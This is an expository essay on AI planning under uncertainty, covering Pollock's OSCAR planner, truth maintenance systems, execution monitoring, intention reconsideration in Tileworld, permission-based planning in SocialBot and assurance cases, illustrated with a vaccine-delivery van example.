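Some goals have more than one part. Before anyone can unload the vaccine at the clinic, for example, the vaccine has to be in the van and the van has to be at the clinic. An agent rarely knows of a single action that would achieve both, so it usually plans for each part separately and combines the two plans. But plans that work separately may not work together, because a step in one may undo something that the other needs. If the van leaves for the clinic first, nobody at the depot can load it. Researchers call a step that could do this a threat.

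Before returning a combined plan, most planners check for threats, which are steps that would undo a condition another step requires. They can look these up because they have a list of every action's effects. Pollock thinks that an agent on its own cannot do this, because it has to work out the effects of its actions by reasoning, and that reasoning may have no end. If the agent uses only first-order logic, a program can list everything that follows from its beliefs, one statement at a time, but no program can always determine that a particular statement will never appear on the list. The agent will therefore find a threat eventually if there is one, but if there is none, it may search forever and never act.

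He also proves a theorem that covers planners that don't divide their goals. A set is recursively enumerable if a program can list all its members, and recursive if a program can determine whether any given thing is a member. A planning conditional is a statement that an action would have a certain result in certain circumstances. According to the theorem, if the set of planning conditionals is recursively enumerable but not recursive, the set of problems paired with correct solutions is not recursively enumerable. So no program can list all the correct plans without also listing some incorrect ones.

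A simple case shows roughly why. Suppose the vaccine is cold at ten o'clock and the agent wants it to be cold after some action. The action is a correct plan if no planning conditional implies that it would warm the vaccine. If a program could list all the correct plans, we could run it alongside one that lists all the planning conditionals and wait for each action to turn up, either on the first list as one that keeps the vaccine cold or on the second as one that warms it. But if we could do this for every action and every condition, the set of conditionals would be recursive, and we assumed that it isn't.

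According to Pollock, people deal with the problem by assuming that their plans won't clash. They look for clashes, and they go ahead if they have found none by the time they have to start. He argues that an agent that waited until it had ruled out every threat could never carry out any plan, because in general it could never be certain. This is his reply to the objection that the assumption is a leap of faith and that a more rational agent would wait.

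### Limiting the search or the domain

Pollock accepts that none of this applies to what he calls applied planning, where the goals are fixed and a person gives the planner all the relevant information. He counts such planners among the successes of artificial intelligence. The delivery agent with its table of three actions is such a case, since comparing each action with the others takes almost no time. Kutluhan Erol, Dana Nau and V. S. Subrahmanian proved that for many STRIPS-style problems, a program can find a plan whenever there is one. Pollock answers that they assume a fixed, finite set of actions with known effects, whereas his agent may have to discover new effects while planning.

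A designer could instead limit the agent's search to ten minutes, so that the van could leave. As with other exceptions, however, the agent would still need a default rule or a completeness premise to infer "no threat" from "no threat found".

The time limit also makes the theorem less important than it first seems. If the van has to leave by half past ten, a search that ends at eleven is no better than one that never ends, so the argument also applies to many domains in which the search is certain to finish. Conversely, a search that might never end may take only a second on an ordinary morning.

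Pollock has a good case that an agent must act on unproved assumptions about its plans, but a weaker one that the planning itself must consist of defeasible reasoning. An agent could run an ordinary planner on whatever it currently believes, and run it again from scratch whenever its beliefs change. In *OSCAR*, a later overview of his design for an intelligent agent, Pollock grants that this might work in principle but thinks it would be very inefficient. He would rather have the agent record which beliefs each part of a plan depends on, so that it can repair only the parts affected. This is a sensible engineering reason, but its weight depends on how long replanning takes, which is almost no time for a plan to load a van and drive it across a bridge.

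The overview also objects to the closed-world assumption, which many planners make and which treats anything not recorded as true as false. Pollock rejects the fastest modern planners because they can't do without this assumption. He points out that somebody who wants to adopt a kitten knows next to nothing about most of the world's kittens but can still choose one. Someone planning to make a peanut butter sandwich may realise halfway through that they don't know where the peanut butter is, and have to look for it before they can finish the plan. The planners in the previous section that work with sets of possible states don't need the assumption for the starting state, although somebody has to supply the set.

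Pollock agrees that agents need probabilities, but he doesn't think an agent could have a complete set of them. A problem described by 300 statements that may each be true or false has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Bayesian networks can store probabilities compactly if most of the statements are independent of each other, but he thinks that in some easy problems they aren't. He proposes that the agent fill the gaps with values it infers defeasibly. An agent that did this would still rely on defaults, but these would be about probabilities.

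### Planning a bridge crossing with OSCAR

*Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans* (Pollock 1998) describes a planner that Pollock built inside OSCAR, his program for general defeasible reasoning. OSCAR infers from reasons that a plan will achieve a goal, as it infers any other conclusion, without a separate procedure for computing plans. It withdraws the conclusion if it finds a defeater.

Here is how it would plan the first two steps of the delivery, loading and crossing, with the same preconditions and effects as before.

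1. The agent wants the vaccine to be in the van and the van to be at the clinic. It splits this into two goals.
2. Working backwards from the first goal, a method called goal regression, it finds that loading would achieve it. The van and the vaccine are already at the depot, so plan 1 is just to load.
3. Working backwards from the second goal, it finds that crossing would achieve it. The van is at the depot and the bridge is open, so plan 2 is just to cross.
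4. It merges these into plan 3, which contains both steps in no particular order. It infers defeasibly that plan 3 will achieve both goals, and provisionally adopts it.
5. It looks for a defeater, and finds that crossing could come first. The van would then not be at the depot for loading.
6. This undercuts the inference from the two smaller plans to plan 3, so the agent retracts plan 3. It still believes that each of the smaller plans would work by itself.
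7. It adds the requirement that loading comes before crossing, and infers defeasibly that the result, plan 4, will achieve both goals. Then it looks for defeaters again.

The agent uses causal links to find the threat in step 5. Each link records what makes a condition true and which later step needs it. For each link in plan 3, the agent checks whether another step could make the condition false in between.

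| Condition | What makes it true | What needs it | Could another step undo it in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van at the depot | the starting state | loading | yes, crossing |
| Vaccine at the depot | the starting state | loading | no |
| Van at the depot | the starting state | crossing | no |
| Bridge open | the starting state | crossing | no |
| Vaccine in the van | loading | the goal | no |
| Van at the clinic | crossing | the goal | no |

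Pollock shows OSCAR's reasoning on a problem with the same structure. Someone in a library wants to know Beethoven's birthday, which the librarian can tell him, and the time, which he can get from a clock elsewhere. OSCAR adopts a plan that allows him to go to the clock before he asks the librarian. It then finds that going to the clock takes him out of the library, retracts the plan, and adopts one in which he asks the librarian first.

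A planner that orders steps arbitrarily might have to undo that choice when it adds more steps, so it can be better to leave the order open. Sometimes the best order also depends on facts that are available only later. For example, someone baking bread has to turn on the oven and fetch the flour, and might as well start with whichever is nearer.

The greater danger is that the agent adopts plan 3 before it has looked for threats. If it started to act between steps 4 and 6, it might send the van across the river empty. A planner that deals with threats before it returns a plan would avoid this mistake. The effects of crossing are already in the agent's files, so checking them first would take very little work. It seems best to use the default only for threats that the agent can't check quickly.

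Reordering does not remove every threat. Suppose crossing the river takes long enough to spoil the vaccine if the van's cooling is off. The vaccine has to be in the van during the crossing, so changing the order won't help. The planner can instead add a step that prevents the harmful effect, here switching on the cooling before the van leaves. Planning researchers call this confrontation.

Crossing could spoil the vaccine, but it won't if the cooling is already on. OSCAR ignores such merely potential threats. Many other planners try to resolve all of them, which may add unnecessary restrictions on the order of steps.

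### How well the planner worked

Pollock modelled the planner on UCPOP, which J. Scott Penberthy and Daniel Weld published in 1992. UCPOP also works backwards from goals and fixes the order of steps only when necessary. The main difference is that UCPOP's search algorithm resolves threats before it returns a plan, while OSCAR proposes the plan first and treats a threat as a defeater.

Pollock tested the OSCAR planner on small worked problems, one of which exposed a gap in its rules. In it, an agent has no money and no food and isn't at the store. It can get money by begging, but taking the bus to the store uses up the money, and so does buying food. OSCAR's first plan was to beg, take the bus and buy food. It retracted this plan because the agent would have no money left at the store. Reordering the steps couldn't help, because the agent needs money for the bus too. The correct plan is to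 beg again after the bus ride. OSCAR could not find it because a rule meant to prevent circular searches stopped it from looking for the same subgoal twice. Pollock had to add rules that let it resume the search from the state the earlier steps would produce.

Pollock also proved that the planner is sound and complete, provided OSCAR searches systematically. Here both terms concern *warranted* plans, meaning plans the agent would still accept after doing all the relevant reasoning. Soundness means that every warranted plan is correct relative to the agent's warranted beliefs, and completeness means that the planner can find such a plan if there is one. The theorems don't guarantee that the plan it holds at a given time is correct, and they couldn't if Pollock is right that the search for threats may never end.

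Pollock later described the planner as "not particularly impressive" and roughly equivalent to UCPOP, but thought it showed that the approach was feasible in principle. He also reported that on 212 problems OSCAR was on average forty times faster than Otter, a well-known theorem prover, but this tested deduction and is not evidence that the planner was fast. By then, researchers considered planners that worked backwards from goals hopelessly inefficient. Pollock thought this was partly unfair, because the faster planners relied on the closed-world assumption, but he admitted that planners like his did not seem able to solve very difficult problems.

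### Changes from outside the plan

OSCAR searches for threats only among the steps of the plan itself, so it would never find a flood that closes the bridge. The agent needs another default for such events. People regularly make plans by presuming only that the particular conditions their plans depend on will last long enough. They don't believe that nothing in the world changes unless the plan changes it, an assumption Pollock calls "obviously silly".

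His rule is that a statement being true at one time is a defeasible reason to believe it is true later, and that this reason weakens over time. A 9:55 report that the bridge is open is therefore a better reason to send the van at ten than a report from the previous evening.

The rule cannot apply to every statement. Suppose the bridge was open at nine and closed at ten. At nine it was true that the bridge was open *or* the ferry was running, because the bridge was open. If the agent carries this statement forward to eleven, along with the newer information that the bridge is closed, it can deduce that the ferry will be running, for which it has no evidence. Pollock restricts the rule to statements he calls temporally projectible, which excludes many statements containing "or". He admits that he has no general way to identify projectible statements.

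Pollock also modifies Shoham's idea of applying such defaults in order of time, which gave the right answer for the Yale shooting problem. He gives priority to earlier times only when a causal law connects the facts, as when striking a dry match lights it. Without this restriction, the method can draw unjustified conclusions. Suppose a driver parks a car, later finds it gone, and knows that somebody stole it at either one o'clock or two. Applied in order of time, the default implies that the car was still there after one o'clock, so the theft must have happened at two, although the driver has no reason to prefer two o'clock.

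### Arguments for and against a step

In OSCAR, a defeater shows that a plan won't work. Other systems also build arguments about the conditions within a plan, or about whether a step is worth taking.

Diego García, Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari combined UCPOP-style planning with defeasible logic programming, in which a program builds and compares arguments based on strict and defeasible rules. In their planner, a step's precondition may hold because an earlier step directly brings it about, or because an argument supports it. Suppose the van can cross only if the bridge will bear its weight. No action directly brings this about, but the agent can leave some crates at the depot and then argue that the bridge will bear the van because it normally bears half-full vans.

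The planner therefore has to look for threats to its arguments as well as to its actions. A step that puts the crates back would remove a fact the argument depends on. Another step might leave the argument's premises true but supply a counterargument. For example, fitting heavy snow chains would leave the van half full but might make it too heavy.

Bench-Capon and Prakken are concerned with whether a step is worth taking. They capture Atkinson's questions about side effects with two defeasible rules. Here *a* is an action, *r* a circumstance, *p* a result, and D means "the agent desires that":

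- If *a* in circumstance *r* brings about *p*, and D*p* and *r* are true, infer D*a*.
- If *a* in circumstance *r* brings about not-*p*, and D*p* and *r* are true, infer ¬D*a*.

Suppose the bridge charges a toll, and the agent has three desires, each connected with a value.

| Desire | Value | Bridge | Upstream crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine arrives by noon | health | for | for |
| The van is back in time for its next job | reliability | for | against |
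| The fleet pays no toll | economy | against | for |

The agent combines the two arguments for the bridge before comparing them with the argument against it. A rule requires it to use all the reasons it has for a conclusion, because an extra reason sometimes weakens the case. The arguments for the bridge and the upstream crossing also attack each other, since the two are rival ways to arrive by noon. The two options don't differ on health, so the choice depends on whether the agent ranks reliability above economy.

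Their method compares ways of achieving a goal the agent has already decided to pursue, so the value of that goal takes priority. It is not meant to determine whether the agent should deliver the vaccine at all. If the clinic cancels, the agent has to remove the goal before applying the method.

Desires can have exceptions too. Richmond Thomason used Reiter-style default rules for desires as well as beliefs, so that an agent can infer its goals and later give them up. The two kinds of default may conflict. If an agent normally wants deliveries to be on time but believes that traffic normally makes them late, it should not conclude that the van will be on time just because it wants this. Thomason prevents this wishful thinking by letting belief defaults override desire defaults.

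### Permission as a precondition

An agent may also need permission for a step, and the people who give permission can change their minds. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, deal with this by adding a precondition to each plan. The agent carries out the plan only if it can establish that the action is permissible to the person concerned. It infers this defeasibly from everything that person has said.

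They represent each instruction by the behaviour it covers, the context in which it applies, and whether it makes the behaviour obligatory, optional or impermissible. Obligations and options both count as permissions, because the instructions only restrict what the agent may do. If a user says that the agent *must* share something, the agent may share it when a suitable plan comes up, but it doesn't look for an opportunity to do so.

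The agent also needs a policy for actions about which the person has said nothing:

- Under prohibitive closure, if the agent can't prove that the person considers an action permissible, it assumes that the action is impermissible.
- Under permissive closure, if the agent can't prove that the person considers an action impermissible, it assumes that the action is permissible.

Both use negation as failure. Olson and colleagues recommend the first for sensitive actions such as sharing private information and the second for simple actions such as walking or sitting.

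When instructions conflict under prohibitive closure, a permission overrides a prohibition only if the prohibition came earlier and is at least as broad as the permission. Any other prohibition that covers the action defeats the permission, either because it came later or because it doesn't cover everything the permission covers.

Their main example is a user called Karli, who gives instructions about her medical records as her family changes. The table shows what the agent may share after each instruction under prohibitive closure. The last row applies the same rules to a repetition of her first instruction.

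| Karli's latest instruction | Prescriptions with her husband | Health conditions with her children | Prescriptions with her mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| None so far | no | no | no |
| Do not share my medical records | no | no | no |
| You may tell my husband my prescriptions | yes | no | no |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | yes | yes | no |
| Do not share my medical records | no | no | no |

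Under permissive closure, the answers in the first row would all be "yes" and the rest of the table would be the same.

The first and last instructions are identical, but the last cancels both exceptions because it comes after them. This is reasonable if Karli has changed her mind, but if she was only reminding the agent of her general policy, she has accidentally cut off her husband and children.

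The order of the instructions doesn't always matter. Suppose Karli says the agent may share her medical records but must not tell her husband about her prescriptions. The narrower prohibition creates an exception whichever she says first. If she instead says the agent may share her records but must not upset her husband, neither instruction is broader than the other. The agent may then share the records except where doing so would upset him, so it has to know what upsets him.

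The context of an instruction can also end a permission. The permission for Karli's husband applies to whoever is married to her, so if she divorced and the agent learned of it, her former husband would lose his access without a new instruction.

### Testing SocialBot

Olson and colleagues tested these rules in SocialBot, an agent that talks to people on Microsoft Teams. Users tell it which foods, drinks and academic subjects they like, and who it may share this with. Its plan for answering a question about someone's preferences requires that it knows of such a preference and is permitted to share it. If it knows of none, it replies that it doesn't know, and if it can't establish permission, it replies that it can't say. The second reply reveals that the person has told it something, and some users might have preferred to keep even that private.

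The test used 1,536 artificial dialogues. In each one, a user states two preferences and gives two instructions, and then another user asks what the first one likes. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to tell Socrates his preferences about drinks, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the right answer is that SocialBot can't say. Both instructions cover telling Socrates that Plato likes juice, and neither is broader than the other, so the prohibition takes precedence.

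SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly. Olson and colleagues calculate that picking at random from the five possible replies would be extremely unlikely to produce this score, but random guessing is a very weak baseline. The dialogues cover every combination in the researchers' own classification of conflicts, and the researchers also supplied the correct answers. The result is therefore good evidence that the program interprets these sentences correctly and applies the rules as its designers intended, but not that the rules match what people mean when they change their instructions.

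The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one type of action, sharing preferences, and used no real conversations. Their method also considers only one person's wishes at a time. If Karli permits the agent to tell her husband about an illness that she shares with her sister, the method can't take the sister's wishes into account. The agent also needs background knowledge to compare instructions. Unless it knows that a prescription is part of a medical record, it can't tell that an instruction about records covers prescriptions.

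### A strict plan with a revisable condition

The rule for carrying out a plan in SocialBot has no exceptions. If the plan's ordinary preconditions are *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the agent may act only when this is true:

*c*₁ ∧ … ∧ *c*ₙ ∧ permissible

The last condition is an explicit premise, like the assumption N in the deductive version of the bridge argument. If the condition is false, the agent doesn't carry out the plan, however useful the plan would be. But the agent establishes the condition non-monotonically. After Karli's second instruction, it can infer that telling her husband about her prescriptions is permissible. When she repeats her first instruction, it can no longer infer this, although all her earlier instructions are still in its files.

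With this design, nobody has to rewrite the plan when Karli changes her mind. The plan for answering a question about her records stays the same after her marriage, and a plan for sending them by post could use the same test. If the exceptions were stored in the plans, someone would have to find and change every plan that involved her records each time she gave a new instruction.

The delivery agent could treat the bridge authority's ban in the same way. Its plan would require the load to be permissible, and the agent would infer this from the authority's notices, including any exemption for emergency deliveries. A new notice could then stop the van without any change to the rules for loading and driving. The designer would still have to choose between the two kinds of closure for loads that no notice covers.

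## How an agent notices that a recommendation no longer holds

A new notice from the bridge authority can stop the van only if the agent rechecks the recommendation it affects. Suppose the agent recommends the bridge route at 10:00, the van leaves, and the agent turns to its next delivery. At 10:05, a report that the bridge is closed arrives in the agent's files. The agent would drop the recommendation if it went through its argument again, whether that argument used a default rule or explicit premises. But if nothing prompts it to do so, the van continues toward the closed bridge.

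To save the delivery, the agent must realize by 10:15 that the bridge closure affects the van. If the van left at ten and turns back at 10:15, it reaches the depot at 10:30, which leaves just enough time for the upstream crossing. The agent may miss this deadline because it never connected the report of the closure with the van, or because nobody checked the bridge.

### Recording what each belief depends on

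A truth maintenance system (TMS) keeps the kind of record that John Pollock wanted for OSCAR. It stores every inference so that it can find the conclusions a change affects. Jon Doyle designed an influential TMS in the late 1970s. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes Doyle's system and then proposes another.

In Doyle's system, every statement is either "in" (the agent believes it) or "out" (the agent doesn't). A statement that is out need not be false. "The bridge is closed" is out if the agent has heard nothing about it. Each justification for a statement has two lists, and it is valid when everything on its inlist is in and everything on its outlist is out. A statement is in if it has a valid justification that doesn't depend, directly or indirectly, on the statement itself.

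When the bridge recommendation is written in this form, the goal, the length of the route and the state of the upstream road are premises, which are always in.

| Statement | Inlist | Outlist | At ten | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed | the authority reports a closure | the report is a hoax | out | in |
| The bridge route will get the vaccine there by noon | the route takes forty minutes | the bridge is closed | in | out |
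| The van should take the bridge | the goal, the bridge route will get the vaccine there by noon | none | in | out |
| The van should go upstream | the goal, the upstream road is clear | the bridge route will get the vaccine there by noon | out | in |

When the report arrives, the system follows the links forward from it and changes the status of all four statements. If the agent later learns that the report was a hoax, the system marks the closure as "out" and the bridge recommendation as "in" again. The agent doesn't have to derive the recommendation again, because the system kept its justification.

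The system also tries to repair contradictions. Suppose nobody reports the closure, and at noon the clinic rings to say that nothing has arrived. The agent marks this as contradicting its prediction. The system then looks for a belief that contributed to the contradiction and that it holds only because something else is out, and it adds a justification for a statement on that belief's outlist. Here the only candidate is the prediction, and the only statement on its outlist is that the bridge is closed, so the system concludes that the bridge is closed. This is right on the morning of the flood. But the system can choose only among exceptions that somebody listed, so it would reach the same conclusion if the van had a flat tyre, and the agent might then keep other vans off an open bridge.

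### Labelling conclusions with their assumptions

Doyle's system can hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which makes it awkward for an agent to compare what would follow from each of two conflicting sources. De Kleer routinely made such comparisons in his work on diagnosing electronic circuits, where a program assumes that every component works and uses the resulting contradictions to find the faulty one.

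His system has no outlists. A justification is a plain conditional, and anything uncertain becomes an assumption. The system labels each statement with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Suppose both the map feed and a traffic camera show the bridge open, and the agent makes these assumptions:

- F: the map feed is current.
- K: the camera picture is current.
- N: nothing else is abnormal.
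- U: the upstream road is clear.

Either source is enough to show that the bridge is open, so that statement has the label {F}, {K}. The claim that the bridge route will work also needs N. The system finds this claim's label by merging one set from each premise's label, in every possible combination, which gives {F, N} and {K, N}. It would discard a merged set that contained a smaller one in the same label or a combination already known to be contradictory (a nogood).

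| Statement | Label at ten | If the feed is stale | If the bridge is certainly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is open | {F}, {K} | {K} | none |
| The bridge route will get the vaccine there by noon | {F, N}, {K, N} | {K, N} | none |
| The van should take the bridge | {F, N}, {K, N} | {K, N} | none |
| The upstream route will get the vaccine there by noon | {U} | {U} | {U} |

If the feed is stale, {F} becomes a nogood. The recommendation loses one of its supports but still holds because the camera supports it. If the bridge is known for certain to be closed, {F} and {K} both become nogoods, because a source that shows an open bridge cannot be current. The recommendation then has no support left.

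If the agent is not certain that the closure report is genuine, it can treat "the closure report is genuine" as another assumption, R. The nogoods are then {F, R} and {K, R}, and the labels stay as they were at ten. A statement holds under a set of assumptions if that set includes one of the sets in its label. The bridge route works under {F, N, U} but not under {R, N, U}, while the upstream route works under both.

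Doyle's outlist works like a default rule. In the newer system, the designer makes an inference retractable by adding an assumption like N, and the program withdraws the inference by contradicting that assumption. de Kleer considers this the only reasonable method, because deleting a justification may require undoing nogoods that depended on it and correcting labels throughout the system. Either system will find the bridge recommendation when the closure is reported, so the choice of representation makes no difference here.

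Keeping records saves work. In one of his toy problems, trying every combination of three binary choices takes 24 slow calculations. Ordinary backtracking takes 14, eight of which are easy to avoid. But labels can grow large, since *n* assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets. The system can handle as many as a thousand assumptions only because small nogoods usually rule out most of the combinations. Unlike Doyle's system, which is designed to find one solution, it is designed to find all of them. A delivery agent that needs one good route can probably use the older design unless its sources often conflict.

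Neither system interprets the statements it records. If the authority's notice uses the name "the Mill Road crossing" and the agent's argument uses "the bridge", the notice doesn't affect the argument until another part of the agent matches the two names. De Kleer calls it crucial that the same statement always gets the same entry, and leaves the matching to the rest of the program.

### What to watch while a plan is under way

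A truth maintenance system responds to a change only after the agent has recorded it. The agent detects changes through execution monitoring, which compares the world with what the rest of the plan requires. Regression identifies these requirements. When the van is loaded but hasn't left, the rest of the plan requires the van to be at the depot with the vaccine inside and the bridge to be open. Once the van reaches the clinic, the plan requires only that it be there with the vaccine inside, so the agent can stop watching the bridge. However, the planner's table treats the whole drive as one action and has no entry for a van that is halfway to the river. To monitor the bridge until the van crosses it, a designer has to divide the drive into stages.

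Now suppose the agent considered a ferry that takes twenty-five minutes but rejected it because of fog. At 9:58 the fog lifts. Every precondition of the bridge plan still holds, including that the bridge is open and the vaccine is at the depot. An agent that watches only those preconditions has no cause to reconsider the ferry, even though its reason for rejecting it is gone.

Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, proposed a remedy. (This is Martha Pollack, not the John Pollock who designed OSCAR.) Their planner watches the facts that led it to choose its plan, including the facts that counted against the alternatives. It creates these monitors as it makes each decision, and watches for changes while it is still planning. For the van they might look like this:

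| What the planner watches | Change | What the planner might do |
|---|---|---|
| The vaccine is at the depot | becomes false | add a step to fetch it, or change plan |
| The vaccine is in the van | becomes true | cut the loading step |
| The bridge is open | becomes false | change route |
| The set of boxes marked for the clinic | gains a box | add a step to load it, or change plan |
| The ferry is running | becomes true | consider going back to the ferry |

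Veloso and colleagues call the bridge and the ferry usability conditions. The planner can't bring these conditions about, so if one fails, adding a step to the plan won't help. The ferry monitor is alternative-based because it belongs to a plan that the planner rejected.

They added monitors to an existing planner, Prodigy, and tested it on artificial problems whose ordinary solutions had between one and thirty steps. In one test, they changed the world after 0, 10 or 20 cycles of planning so that a shorter solution became possible. The planner finished sooner with monitors, and saved more time when the change came earlier. In another test, they removed a condition that the current plan needed and that no action could restore. The planner produced faulty plans without monitors, but switched to a plan that worked when it had them. These results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but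 only weak evidence that it monitors the right things, because the researchers chose changes that their monitors covered.

A monitor can watch only alternatives that the planner has included. If a new ferry company started up that morning, nothing would alert the agent. The method also ignored differences in cost between actions. If the ferry was already running and became faster, no condition would change from false to true, so no monitor would respond.

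### The cost of thinking again

Monitoring every condition takes too many resources, and responding to every change can be worse. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* criticises schemes that replan as soon as a precondition fails, because they don't account for the resources that monitoring uses or the possibility that the failure is temporary. A traffic jam, for example, may not matter if the driver won't reach it for several hours.

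Replanning also takes time. Suppose the agent needs five minutes to weigh each traffic report, and a new one comes in every five minutes. If it always finishes weighing the latest report before it sends the van, the van never leaves. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) made the general point that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that the world will change in ways that undermine the assumptions it is deliberating from. (The second of these is the David Israel who had attacked non-monotonic logic eight years earlier.)

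The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks this is part of what intentions are for. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with each other, so a prior intention should resist reconsideration. People often leave an intention alone out of habit, without deciding to, and he thinks following this habit can be rational because having it is beneficial overall. He restricts this view to avoid something like what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is sticking to a generally useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better.

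An agent can copy this habit by using a filter that, once it has adopted a plan, ignores conflicting options unless they look important enough to trigger an override. For the van, a report of slow traffic might not pass the filter, but a report of a closed bridge should. Designing the override is difficult because an ideal agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its mind, and it usually can't know that without reconsidering. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, bases the override on comparisons between individual factors that determine the agent's preferences, instead of on how desirable each prospect is overall. This seems promising for the van, since comparing the overall merits of two routes is most of the work the filter was supposed to save.

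### Experiments in Tileworld

Researchers have measured the value of commitment in a simulated world called Tileworld. Pollack and Ringuette designed it to test their hypothesis that the best reasoning policy depends largely on the environment (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). An agent moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets.

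In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare "bold" agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with "cautious" ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. Their results showed that committing to a plan can be worthwhile. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld. The agent had more to deliberate about because it also had to buy fuel and build stockpiles, and it scored more for filling a hole with tiles of a matching shape.

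She tested 14 levels of commitment in worlds with 11 different rates of change and ran each combination 51 times, for a total of 7,854 trials. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance. She measured effectiveness, a normalised version of the agent's score. In the table, *t* is the difference between the most and least committed agents relative to the random variation in their scores.

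| Rate of change | *t* | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | below 0.15 |
| 5 | 3.15 | below 0.0025 |
| 20 | 7.00 | below 0.0005 |
| 50 | 2.26 | below 0.02 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | below 0.25 |

The most committed agent had the higher average effectiveness at every rate, but by at most about 0.11, while the agents' effectiveness ranged from almost zero to about 0.65. The difference was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rate. In the slowest world, scores varied a great deal because the agent could sometimes complete every task whatever its policy. In the fastest, both agents did very badly. Making an already committed agent more committed did not improve its score.

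Pollack explains the peak in the middle by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options arise, so a filter saves little reasoning, and the agent usually has time to consider them anyway. As the world speeds up, the filter saves more reasoning, but the agent also loses more from each opportunity that the filter hides.

These results support a filter for routine traffic reports, but they are much weaker evidence about the closed bridge because they are averages over many small tasks. A Tileworld agent that ignores a change may lose a few points and go on to the next hole, whereas the van has one delivery and a deadline. The fleet's designer could reasonably make the agent bold in general and still let any report of a closure through the filter.

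In a later paper, *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning*, van Zee and Icard treat the choice between thinking and acting as a decision problem. They model Tileworld as a Markov decision process, in which the results of an action depend only on the action and the current state. They give the agent several strategies for deciding when to think.

### What makes a premise possible to monitor

An agent can monitor a premise only if someone has stated it. A system that generates monitors from preconditions would not check that the vaccine stays in the van during the drive, because the planner's table does not include that assumption.

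The agent must also be able to observe whether the premise is true, or at least observe something closely connected with it, such as the bridge's published weight limit or the time of the map feed's last update.

Finally, the observation must be able to trigger a response. The agent must have recorded which recommendation depends on the premise, its filter must let the observation through, and someone must still be able to act on it. A camera image showing the closure at 10:18 doesn't help a van that left at 10:00, even though the premise was explicit and the image is clear.

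A designer can easily state a completeness premise, such as "no exception holds beyond those three", and attach a response to it, such as having the van wait while the agent calls the dispatcher. But the agent has no single thing to observe, because ice, a strike and a marathon would each make the premise false and each would show up somewhere different. To watch for all of them, a program would need the list of exceptions that the premise was meant to replace. In a TMS, N remains until some other part of the agent supplies a reason against it.

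Some completeness premises are easier to monitor because they concern a definite set of things. In a military example from Veloso and colleagues, a planner must make a river impassable by destroying every crossing that troops could use. It plans for the crossings it knows about and monitors the set, so if somebody discovers another bridge, the planner adds the goal of destroying it. "These are all the boxes for the clinic" can be monitored in the same way because the depot keeps an inventory. "Nothing else can stop the van" is harder to monitor because nobody has a list of everything that could stop it.

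The agent can instead watch for the effects of an exception. Suppose the van carries a tracker and should be halfway to the bridge at 10:10. If it is still at the depot then, something has delayed it, and the agent can respond without knowing whether the cause is a strike, a flat battery or a sick driver. This method catches exceptions that nobody thought of, but only after they have begun to delay the van. If the bridge is closed, the van stays on schedule until it reaches the barrier at 10:20, five minutes too late to turn back and still arrive by noon. To detect the closure in time, the agent needs a camera at the bridge or a report from there, so somebody must already have thought that the bridge might close.

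## Whether explicit premises make failures safer

A van that stops at a closed bridge has failed, whether its agent used a default rule or a list of explicit premises. The argument for explicit premises is that people can do more about such a failure. They can trace it afterwards to a false premise, in this case that the bridge was open. They could also have reviewed that premise before the van left, monitored it on the way, or built the agent to avoid the bridge until somebody had proved the premise.

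### Tracing a failure to a false premise

If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false. An investigator who has the agent's premises can therefore check them one at a time: the state of the bridge, the length of the route, and the clinic's deadline. She doesn't have to check the agent's reasoning as well.

But anyone can make an argument valid. If it has premises P₁ to Pₙ and conclusion C, we only need to add this:

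P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ → C

C now follows by modus ponens, however poor the original argument was. An agent might reason that the van is blue, and that if the van is blue, it should take the bridge. When the van meets the barrier, the investigator can correctly trace the failure to the second premise. But she has learned only that the van's colour was a bad reason to take the bridge, which was just as obvious before anyone added the premise.

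A completeness premise is more defensible but can be almost as uninformative. Suppose ice delays the van on Monday, a strike delays it on Tuesday and the driver is ill on Wednesday. If the agent's last premise is "nothing else is abnormal", the investigator finds the same false premise each day. That premise covers every doubt about the route, so she can't learn from it what to change before Thursday. Tracing a failure is useful when the false premise is specific enough to act on. If "the map feed is current" is false, for example, the fleet can get a better feed.

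### Premises in assurance cases

Engineers have tried reasoning from explicit premises on a much larger scale. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, they write assurance cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has some important property. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

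A method called Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, comes close to the deductive approach. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for mainly deductive arguments, with inductive steps only "if absolutely necessary", and for a systematic search for defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, illustrate the method with an electrician who has installed a light and wants to show that it is OK. He argues that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. He also needs a "sideclaim" that there is nothing else to consider, which is a completeness premise. The step then has this form:

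sideclaim ∧ subclaims → parent claim

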